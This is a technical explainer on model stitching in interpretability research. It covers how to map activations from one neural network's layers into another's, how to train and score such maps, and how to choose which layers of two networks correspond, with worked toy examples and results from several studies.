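# Choosing layers when mapping between neural network representations for interpretability

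## What does it mean to map one network's layers to another's?

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps, and between steps it holds long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody chose. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent and what the network does with them. One method is to train a function that converts the internal numbers of the network being studied into those of a second network, often one that researchers already have tools for, and continue the study there. Researchers have to decide where to take the numbers out of the first network and where to put them into the second. That decision affects both whether training finds a usable function and whether the result accurately describes the first network, which are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

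### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network with $m$ layers is a chain of functions, $f = f_m \circ \dots \circ f_1$, in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The activation of layer $i$ is the vector it produces for an input $x$. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) uses $f_{\leq i}$ for the first $i$ layers and $f_{>i}$ for the rest. The activation is then $f_{\leq i}(x)$, and $f(x) = f_{>i}(f_{\leq i}(x))$ for any $i$.

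The position of a number in that vector means little by itself. If you reorder a layer's neurons and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function, but the layer's activations appear in a different order. Moving activations from one network into another therefore requires a map that translates between them. Copying them directly fails even when the two networks are identical except for the order of their neurons, as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*.

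Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of this running vector as a "residual stream" that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

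$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where the attention part moves information between tokens, $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after attention has added its share, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. Unrolled, the stream at any layer is the embedding of the input plus everything that the layers so far have added.

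The stream has the same width at every layer, so a map of a given shape can start or end at any layer. No operation in the network singles out the stream's individual axes, so it may encode information along any direction. A map between two streams therefore needs a full matrix, because pairing individual neurons would miss most of what the streams encode. Studies usually apply the same map to every token's vector, though some use only the last token's vector, which is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt.

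### Joining two networks

Call the network under study the source network, $f$, and the other the receiving network, $g$. Cut $f$ after layer $i$, enter $g$ after layer $j$, and put a map $T$ in between. The result is the stitched network:

$$x \;\mapsto\; g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\leq i}(x))\big).$$

Only $T$ is trained, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. The idea goes back to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi's 2015 work on image classifiers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) named the hybrids Frankenstein networks.

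The layer indices $i$ and $j$ need not be equal, and when the networks differ in depth it is not clear what "equal" would mean. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to the medium version. They mapped the activations entering layer 6 of the small model to those entering layer 10 of the medium model, and chose layer 10 using a statistical similarity score. The activation vectors have 768 numbers in the small model and 1,024 in the medium one, so an affine map between them has 787,456 parameters, compared with about 350 million in the medium model. The stitched network predicted text with a loss of 3.08 (lower is better), while the small model alone scores 3.07 and the medium one 2.77. The medium model's upper layers, using activations mapped from the small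 model, therefore performed about as well as the small model does alone, but no better. The same procedure worked less well with two of Google's Gemma 2 models, where the stitched network had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone.

### Families of map

How much freedom should $T$ have? The tightest family in common use is the orthogonal maps, which rotate and reflect. They leave every distance and angle between activations as it was, and in their plain form they need layers of equal width. Affine maps, $T(u) = uM + b$ for an activation $u$ written as a row, can also stretch, shear, shift and discard directions, and as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note, they generally preserve neither distances nor angles. A small multilayer network goes further and can bend the space:

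$$T(u) = \sigma(uW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that acts on each number separately.

The linear families have exact solutions. If the rows of $A$ are the source activations for $n$ inputs and the rows of $B$ are the receiving activations for the same inputs, the matrix that brings $AM$ closest to $B$ in squared error is $M = A^{\dagger}B$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. The best orthogonal matrix is $M = UV^{\top}$, where $USV^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $A^{\top}B$. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two on image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and on the later layers the orthogonal matrix did as well as the unrestricted one. Ridge regression, a common choice for language models, adds a penalty on large weights and also has an exact solution.

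How much a nonlinear map improves on a linear one depends on the networks and the layer. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, which also learned from text, and tested the hybrid on classifying satellite photographs. With the join after layer 2 of 24, a linear map gave 26.1% accuracy and a two-layer network gave 51.7%. After layer 22, the figures were 69.6% and 71.8%. From SigLIP2 to DINOv2, the linear map lost only 3.5 points even at layer 2. A more flexible map, which could mix information between parts of the image, mostly did worse than the two-layer network.

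*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a map between language models transfers a "refusal direction", a vector that makes a model decline requests when added to its activations. The direction mapped by ridge regression had 54% of the effect of the receiving model's own refusal direction, and a nonlinear kernel map fitted to the same data gave the same result.

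Most researchers use affine maps, mainly because a sufficiently powerful map can learn to turn any representation into any other. As Bansal and colleagues point out, its success is then no evidence about the representation it started from. To check their own simple maps, they stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained one. The stitched network did badly, as one would hope, especially when the join was deep.

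### Two ways to train the map

Layer matching asks $T$ to reproduce the receiving layer's own activation for the same input:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x \,\big\| T(f_{\leq i}(x)) - g_{\leq j}(x) \big\|^2 .$$

Fitting a map this way needs no labels, and it needs no further runs of either network once the activations are stored. Balogh and Jelasity fitted their affine maps this way from only 100 images. Chen and colleagues trained two maps at once, one in each direction, and added a penalty that pushes each map to undo the other.

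Task training ignores the receiving layer's activation and looks at what comes out at the end:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\leq i}(x))),\, y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on some task and $y$ the right answer. Csiszárik and colleagues used the receiving network's own output in place of $y$, tried true labels as well, and found that it made little difference. Here the training signal has to travel back through all the fixed layers of $g_{>j}$ before it reaches $T$.

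Layer matching penalizes errors equally in every direction of the receiving space, including directions that no later layer of $g$ responds to. Task training penalizes only the errors that affect the output, so $T$ is free to make others. As a result, task training gave better task performance in the experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues. On ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, it gave nearly the accuracy of the original network at almost every layer, while accuracy collapsed at several layers under layer matching. This does not show that task training found the better correspondence between the two layers.

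There are intermediate objectives. Mai and colleagues propose final-feature matching, which compares the two networks' last features instead of their activations at the join. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes a variant in which the stitched network has to match the source network's behaviour. This is a natural choice when the goal is to explain the source, but nearly all other work scores the stitched network against the receiving network or the task.

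### What the maps are for

The oldest use of these mappings is to compare networks. Bansal and colleagues asked whether good networks learn similar internal representations regardless of their starting weights or training task, or whether each learns its own. They measured the "stitching penalty", the error of the stitched network minus that of the receiving network. The penalty is in units of accuracy, whereas CKA and other similarity scores compare two sets of activations directly and give a number between 0 and 1. The penalty also depends on direction, since $f$'s early layers may work well in $g$ even when $g$'s early layers work poorly in $f$.

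A newer use of mapping is to save work by transferring interpretability tools between models. A probe that detects whether an answer is correct, a steering vector that changes behaviour, and a sparse autoencoder that breaks activations into separate features are each built for one model's activation space. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) note that rebuilding such tools for each model is burdensome as new models appear ever faster, and that findings made on different models are difficult to compare. Chen and colleagues transferred a sparse autoencoder from a small model to a larger one and used it as the starting point for training, which saved 30% to 50% of the computation at high levels of accuracy.

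In the most ambitious use, the receiving network is a verbalizer, a language model that takes the source network's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer open-ended questions of this kind. A comparison may only need to show that two layers are compatible, but a verbalizer's answers are claims about the source network that someone may act on.

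### Learnable and faithful

A map is learnable if it fits data that played no part in training it. For layer matching the usual measure is the share of variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\| T(f_{\leq i}(x)) - g_{\leq j}(x) \|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\| g_{\leq j}(x) - \mu \|^2},$$

with $\mu$ the average receiving activation. A perfect map scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0. For task training the counterpart is the stitched network's accuracy on test data. The held-out data are essential. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and the training set 4,000 inputs, a linear map can nearly always reproduce the receiving activations exactly, however unrelated the two networks are. It also matters where the data come from. The map of Armstrong and colleagues that carried 54% of the refusal effect had learned from ordinary questions on many subjects; one fitted only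 to school mathematics problems carried 2%.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the source network itself both represents and uses. Barez and colleagues include the same two conditions in their definition of a feature, whose activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it.

A toy case shows how much a map's learnability can differ from its faithfulness. Take three independent bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The source network computes $h = a \text{ XOR } b$ in its middle layer (1 if exactly one of them is 1), carries $c$ along unchanged, and outputs $y = h \text{ AND } c$. Suppose the quantity to predict in the receiving network is also $h$. We can then compare how well a map can predict it from each layer of the source.

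| Source layer | What it holds | $R^2$ of the best affine map | $R^2$ of the best map of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $a, b, c$ | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | $h, c$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output | $y$ | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The middle layer contains $h$, so mapping from it is trivial. At the input, knowing $a$ alone still leaves even odds on $h$, because $b$ is a fair coin toss. The same is true of knowing $b$ alone, and $c$ is independent of $h$. Each input bit therefore has zero correlation with $h$, as does any weighted sum of them, so the best affine map outputs one half for every input.

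At the output, $y = 1$ guarantees that $h = 1$. But $y$ is 0 three quarters of the time, and $h$ is still 1 in a third of those cases. The best guess for $h$ is therefore $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}y$, with an average squared error of 1/6. The variance of $h$ is 1/4, so the map explains $1 - \tfrac{1/6}{1/4} = \tfrac{1}{3}$ of it. A more flexible map would not help, because any function of a single bit is affine. The output has lost some of the information about $h$, whereas the input has all of it, but in a form that an affine map cannot use.

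Training the map on the task can hide that loss of information. If the receiving layer holds the pair $(h, c)$ and the rest of the receiving network computes AND, an affine map can send the source's output $y = h \text{ AND } c$ to $(y, 1)$. The stitched network then gives the right answer on every input, but the mapped activation has the wrong value of $h$ for a quarter of inputs and the wrong value of $c$ for half of them.

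The input layer is the more troubling row. A network with two hidden units recovers $h$ from it without error:

$$h = \max(0,\, a+b) - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1).$$

This map fits held-out data as well as any map could. But the source network does not represent $a \text{ XOR } b$ at its input, since it has computed nothing there yet. The map itself computes the XOR, and it would fit just as well on a source network that never computes XOR at any layer, because the input bits are the same for every network.

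In this example, we can't expose the error by changing the supposed $h$ and checking whether the output responds as it should. To flip the $h$ that the map reads from the input while leaving $b$ alone, we have to flip $a$. The network then computes a different $h$ in its middle layer, and $y$ changes as predicted.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for the task, even under interventions, if the maps may be arbitrarily complex. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, using a task in which the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The models could not do the task, but the maps reached 100% on the standard intervention test. Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents such spurious matches but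 misses whatever a network encodes nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that networks encode some things that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

An affine map doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. If the toy network still computes $h$ in the middle layer but outputs only $c$, the affine map from the middle layer fits as perfectly as before, even though the network no longer uses $h$. This time an intervention does reveal the difference, since flipping $h$ in the middle layer doesn't change the output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raises the same problem for probes, which can find information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows the problem in experiments, where removing features that a probe relied on but the model's output did not depend on changed the probe's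 reading but not the model's behaviour.

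## Which layers of two networks correspond?

In the toy network above, the right source layer was easy to identify because we knew what every layer held. Nobody knows that about a trained network, and a source with 32 layers and a receiving network with 26 have 832 possible pairs. Fitting a map for each pair is possible but slow, so researchers usually narrow the choice first. Some compute a similarity score for every pair and choose the pair with the highest score. Others go by position and assume that the layer halfway through one network matches the layer halfway through the other. A few recent methods match all the layers jointly.

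### Similarity scores

To score a pair, run the same $n$ inputs through both networks. Let the rows of $A$ be the source layer's activations and the rows of $B$ the receiving layer's, after subtracting each neuron's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the two with linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F},$$

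where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the dot product of $AA^{\top}$ and $BB^{\top}$, two $n \times n$ tables that record how similar each input is to every other input in that layer. The score is therefore high when both layers treat the same inputs as alike, whichever neurons they use to do it. Rotating either layer's activations, or multiplying them all by one number, leaves the score as it was. Stretching them along a single direction changes it.

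Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older technique, is also unaffected by stretching. It finds the weighted sum of $A$'s neurons and the weighted sum of $B$'s neurons that correlate most strongly, with correlation $\rho_1$, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either layer. This invariance seems useful for someone who plans to fit an affine map, but it also gives a direction carrying a billionth of the variance as much weight as the main one.

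Two variants try to repair this. SVCCA first reduces each layer to its leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance), keeping enough of them to explain, say, 99% of the variance, and then averages the correlations between what remains:

$$\mathrm{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{\min(k_A,k_B)}\sum_i \rho_i ,$$

with $k_A$ and $k_B$ the numbers of components kept. It ignores whatever falls below the threshold, and above it ignores how large each component is. SVCCA is still in use for choosing layers when researchers transfer features between language models. PWCCA keeps every direction but weights the correlations by how much each one contributes to $A$'s neurons:

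$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j\rangle| ,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum found in $A$ and $a_j$ is the column of $A$ for neuron $j$. The weights come from $A$ alone, so swapping the two layers changes the result. So does rotating $A$, because the formula adds up absolute values neuron by neuron.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart the activations remain after the best rotation or reflection of one layer onto the other. Substituting the best orthogonal matrix from the previous section into the squared error gives

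$$d(A,B)^2 = \min_{M^{\top}M = I}\|AM - B\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\|A^{\top}B\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. For the closed-form solution, Klabunde and colleagues refer to a 1966 paper by Peter Schönemann. If we first scale both layers to $\|A\|_F = \|B\|_F = 1$, the squared distance runs from 0 to 2 and ignores overall size as well as rotation.

A small calculation shows how differently these scores can behave. Take four inputs and two layers of two neurons each. One neuron in each layer responds to the inputs with the pattern $u = (1,1,-1,-1)$, so the layers share it. The other neuron has the pattern $v = (1,-1,1,-1)$ in layer $A$ and $w = (1,-1,-1,1)$ in layer $B$. The three patterns are uncorrelated, and each has squared length 4. Then $B^{\top}A$ has a single nonzero entry, 4, while $A^{\top}A$ and $B^{\top}B$ are both diagonal with entries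 4 and 4, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+4^2}} = \frac{16}{32} = 0.5 .$$

If the shared neuron is three times as strong in both layers, the nonzero entry of $B^{\top}A$ becomes 36, the diagonals become 36 and 4, and CKA rises to $1296/1312 = 0.99$. The table gives the other scores and two further cases.

| | All neurons equally strong | Shared neuron 3× in both | Unshared neuron 3× in both | Unshared 3× in $A$, shared 3× in $B$ |
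|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| CCA, and SVCCA at 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| $R^2$ of the best affine map from $A$ to $B$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the last column, an affine map explains 90% of the receiving layer's variance, although CKA is only 0.11. The shared pattern is weak in $A$, but the map can multiply it by three. CKA compares two layers without fitting a map between them, so a low score does not rule out a good affine map. Kornblith and colleagues still had a reason to give large principal components more weight. In their experiments, networks trained from different starting weights had similar large components, which mostly determine the distances between inputs.

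They also proved that a score with CCA's full invariance is useless for wide layers. All layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and with linearly independent activations, get the same score against a given partner. This happens for the same reason that a linear map from 4,096 neurons can fit 4,000 inputs perfectly.

### The layer-identification test

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity scores on networks with identical architectures, where the matching layers are known. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, starting each copy from different random weights. For every layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer of another. A good score should pick the layer at the same position.

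Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. PWCCA did so 11.1% of the time and SVCCA 9.9%, or 15.1% with squared correlations, about what guessing among ten layers would give. Plain CCA scored 1.4%. Linear regression, which amounts to fitting the affine map of layer matching and comparing its $R^2$, scored 45.4%. Quality of fit was therefore a much weaker guide to a layer's position than CKA.

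The result did a lot to make CKA the standard score, but it depended on the kind of network. When the same researchers repeated the test on the 12 sublayers of a transformer's encoder, which all have the same width, every score passed, and a version of CCA was among the best. The test also assumes that two training runs put the same computation at the same layer. That is plausible for copies of one architecture, but networks of different depth have no known correct matching to test against. Kornblith and colleagues compared such networks using CKA and found that the deeper network's extra layers seemed to fall between the shallower network's layers rather than after them.

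### Blocks of near-identical layers

In one network, where each layer had been repeated eight times, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, as measured by CKA. Classifiers trained on the activations of successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, also found long runs of layers with nearly the same representation in standard architectures. They trained ResNet image classifiers of many widths and depths and computed CKA between all layers within each one. The larger networks had such a run, which they called a block structure, mostly in the last two of the three stages. The block structure depends on network size relative to the amount of training data, since narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

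In these layers a single principal component explains most of the variance, and it carries over from each layer to the next. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that component, the block almost disappeared. This follows from the formula for CKA, which reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' dominant components when one component dominates each layer. The other components then have almost no effect on the score, as in the second column of the table above.

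All the layers of a block therefore get nearly the same score against any partner layer, and sampling noise decides which one scores highest. When two networks are compared, the dominant component is specific to each network, so a block in one resembles nothing in the other (third column of the table), even if the smaller components have a lot in common. Layers outside the blocks did match reasonably well across architectures. Nguyen and colleagues could also delete some of the layers inside a block with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that those layers were doing little computation.

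### Chance levels and the best of many pairs

A similarity score can be high with no relationship between the layers at all. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to the width of the layers. For independent activations with unit variance, the expected squared size of the cross-covariance matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\tfrac{1}{n-1}A^{\top}B\Big\|_F^2 = \frac{d_A d_B}{n-1},$$

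with $d_A$ and $d_B$ the numbers of neurons, so it grows with the width of both layers and shrinks only slowly as inputs are added. If the activations are Gaussian and both layers have $d$ neurons, CKA comes to roughly $d/(n+d)$. Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons, compared on 1,024 inputs, would score about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have neurons, so the inflation is usually milder. Procrustes distance suffers from it too.

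Neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two layers share, averaged over all inputs. The neighbours in each layer are the inputs with the closest activations. For $n$ inputs, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of layer width, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Searching for the best pair of layers inflates the score further, because the highest of many random scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that for $M$ pairs of layers, the expected maximum can exceed the average by an amount of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the chance scores. They simulated pairs of unrelated "networks" made of random numbers, with 2 to 128 layers each, and the best CKA score rose with the number of layers.

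Their correction works by shuffling. Reorder the inputs of one network, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as the other's, and use the same order for all its layers. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and note the highest. After, say, 200 shuffles, take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of these maxima exceed, and rescale the score actually observed:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

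Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the selection inflates the result all over again.

Gröger and colleagues used the procedure to recheck a well-known claim by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that networks converge on a common representation as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correlation between the best CKA score over all layers and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that as models become more capable, their representations converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

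Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the second half of that claim. The maximum similarity expected by chance across layers grows with the number of directions that activations effectively spread over, so correcting for it can lower some models' scores more than others' and reverse a trend by itself. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either the middle ones or the last, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question. They also note that CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree about the same two models without either being wrong, because distorting all distances while preserving their order lowers CKA but leaves every point's nearest neighbours the same.

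For choosing layers, the dispute about trends matters less than the chance level itself. Subtracting one threshold from all the scores doesn't change which pair scores highest, but it shows whether that pair scores higher than the best pair one would find between unrelated networks. The chance level depends on how spread out the activations are, so it can differ between layers of the same width. This is a reason to look at each pair's shuffled score before ranking the pairs.

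### Layers across language models

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) used neighbour overlap to compare 24 open language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the last token's activation at every layer, and compared each text's ten nearest neighbours for every pair of layers in every pair of models.

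One of their texts was an announcement about ice climbing. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours were the same at layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and many of these ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. By layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours had changed, and six of the new ones were also neighbours at layer 40 of the Gemma model. So a text's neighbours change with depth, and they change similarly in two models trained by different companies.

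For every pair of models, the most similar layers lie at about the same relative depth. In a grid of similarity scores with one model's layers along each side, the high scores run along the diagonal, from the pair of first layers to the pair of last layers. The two models' middle layers are as similar to each other as their early layers or their late layers are.

The correspondence is not exactly proportional, though. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so strict proportion would pair layer 10 of the Llama model with layer 13 of the Gemma model, not layer 20. The deviation from proportion is larger between Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32. Their early layers correspond almost one to one, and the smaller model compresses the middle of the larger one. Layer 10 of the Mistral model would then match a layer near 10 in the Llama model, whereas proportion gives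 layer 25. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs about the same number of layers to parse its input, while a larger model can use more layers in the middle for abstract work.

To test the diagonal statistically, they compared the average score of the pairs near it with the average of all the others. Where one model has $n$ layers and the other $m$, with $n \geq m$, they counted layers $i$ and $j$ as near the diagonal if

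$$j \;\leq\; i \;\leq\; j + (n-m).$$

Scores were higher inside this band than outside it for every pair of models. The largest p-value was 0.005, using a resampling method that accounts for the similarity of adjacent layers. This is strong evidence that layers correspond in order. But the band is wide enough to include three rules for pairing layers. Counting from the input gives the pairs along one edge, counting from the output gives those along the other, and matching by proportional depth gives pairs between them. The test therefore provides no evidence for one of these rules over another.

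The pattern also depends on the text. When one model processed English books and the other processed the German translations, the diagonal was faint, with the best matches in the middle layers. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers diverged on prompts that contained instructions. So a pairing found on one kind of text may not hold on the text a researcher wants to study.

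### Pairing by position

Many projects skip the scores and use a fixed rule. Let the source have $L_s$ layers and the receiving network $L_r$, both counted from 1. Pairing by relative depth matches receiving layer $j$ with source layer

$$i = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_r}\, j \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Command-V, a method for transferring fine-tuned behaviour from one language model to another, uses this rule and fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers. The alternative is to count back from the output, which gives $i = j + (L_s - L_r)$. According to Sudakov and colleagues, a system called Cache-to-Cache, in which language models exchange stored internal states, pairs its layers this way.

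Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, and Gemma-2-2B, with 26, show how far the rules can differ:

| Receiving layer (of 26) | Source layer by relative depth (of 32) | Source layer counting from the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 13 |
| 13 | 16 | 19 |
| 20 | 24 | 26 |
| 26 | 32 | 32 |

The rules give the same pairing at the last layer and differ more towards the first. Counting from the output never uses source layers 1 to 6, and pairs the receiving network's first layer with source layer 7. That makes sense if the networks are alike mainly in the last steps of forming a prediction. If the source is the shallower network, this rule leaves the first receiving layers without a partner. Relative depth pairs the first layers with each other and the last layers with each other, and spreads the difference in depth evenly in between, but the comparison of the Llama and Mistral models did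 not find the difference spread that way.

A score can also give a different match from both relative depth and counting from the output. The score Chen and colleagues used paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium's 24. Relative depth would have paired layer 6 with about layer 12, and counting from the output would have paired it with about layer 18.

### Pairing all layers together

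When each source layer simply takes its best match, several may choose the same receiving layer and leave others unused, and the pairing changes if the networks switch roles. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, avoid this by solving for the whole pairing at once. Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from a set of suppliers to a set of customers at the lowest total cost. Shah and Khosla apply it first to neurons. For source layer $i$ and receiving layer $j$, they find the cheapest way to distribute the neurons of one over the neurons of the other, where the cost is low for neurons whose responses correlate. The resulting cost $C_{ij}$ then goes into a second transport problem, over layers:

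$$\min_{P \geq 0}\; \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{L_s}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{L_r}.$$

The weight $P_{ij}$ is the share of the match that falls on that pair of layers.

Shah and Khosla tested the method on six pairs of Llama and Qwen models. They averaged activations over all tokens of each prompt, reconstructed one model's neuron activations from the other's, and correlated the reconstructions with the real values on held-out prompts. The weights in $P$ lay along the diagonal, meaning that layers matched in order, although the method doesn't require this. This agrees with what Wolfram and Schein found using a different score.

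Shah and Khosla also observed that one layer of a shallow model spreads over several consecutive layers of a deep one, and they interpreted this as the deep model dividing a step of computation into smaller ones. The constraints alone would produce much of this spreading. With 32 source layers and 26 receiving layers, the weights into each receiving layer must total 1/26, but the weights out of each source layer can total at most 1/32, so every receiving layer must be matched to at least two source layers. They prove that when the two models have equal depth, the best solution is always one to one.

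The reconstruction scores give only limited support for pairing layers carefully. Optimal transport beat the best-match method in all six cases, for example by 0.558 to 0.505 between the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. But a control that kept the neuron matching and randomly shuffled the layer weights scored 0.510 for that pair, and it beat the best-match method in four of the six cases. Blending several layers, even the wrong ones, often helped more than finding the single best one. Optimal transport scored between 0.01 and 0.05 higher than the control.

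### Learning the pairing from data

Sudakov and colleagues propose MATCHA, a method that trains the layer pairing and the map together. Its input is a matrix $H$ of the source model's activations for one prompt, with one row for each of the $L_s$ layers. It predicts the receiving model's corresponding matrix, which has $L_r$ rows.

The mechanism is attention, which transformers also use to decide how much each token should draw on the others. Every receiving layer has a query, a vector of $d$ numbers learned in training. The queries are the same for all prompts, because the receiving model's activations are what the map has to predict and are not available when it is in use. Every source layer has a key, computed from its activation by a learned matrix, $K = HW_K$. Comparing each query with each key gives a table of weights,

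$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

with $L_r$ rows and $L_s$ columns. The softmax makes all weights positive and each row sum to 1. Row 13 then lists how much each source layer contributes to receiving layer 13, and a researcher can read the pairing straight off the table.

The product $\alpha H$ gives each receiving layer a blend of source layers, in the source model's coordinates. A single matrix $W$, shared by all layers, maps these blends into the receiving model's coordinates, giving $Z = \alpha HW$. A small network $\mathrm{FF}$ adds a nonlinear correction, so the prediction is $Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z)$. Training minimizes the squared error over all receiving layers, after rescaling each layer so that those with large activations do not dominate. This is layer matching, as defined earlier, done for all receiving layers at once.

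Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. Pairing each model with every other, as both source and receiver, gives 42 ordered pairs. The prompts came from LIMA, a varied set of about a thousand instructions, with 300 more for testing. They used only the activation of each prompt's final token, just before the model begins its answer, so a layer pairing that holds there may not hold in the middle of a text.

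Recall measures how often the mapped activation is closer to the correct receiving activation than to any other test prompt's. Token overlap takes an activation's five neighbours before and after mapping and measures how much their predicted next tokens overlap. The baselines pair layers differently from MATCHA, and some also map features differently.

| Method | Recall, equal depth | Recall, deeper to shallower | Recall, shallower to deeper | Token overlap, equal depth | Token overlap, deeper to shallower | Token overlap, shallower to deeper |
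|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.449 |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 | 0.447 | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| Counting from the output | 0.716 | 0.759 | – | 0.449 | 0.407 | – |
| Layers weighted by CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.311 |
| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.281 |
| Optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.101 |

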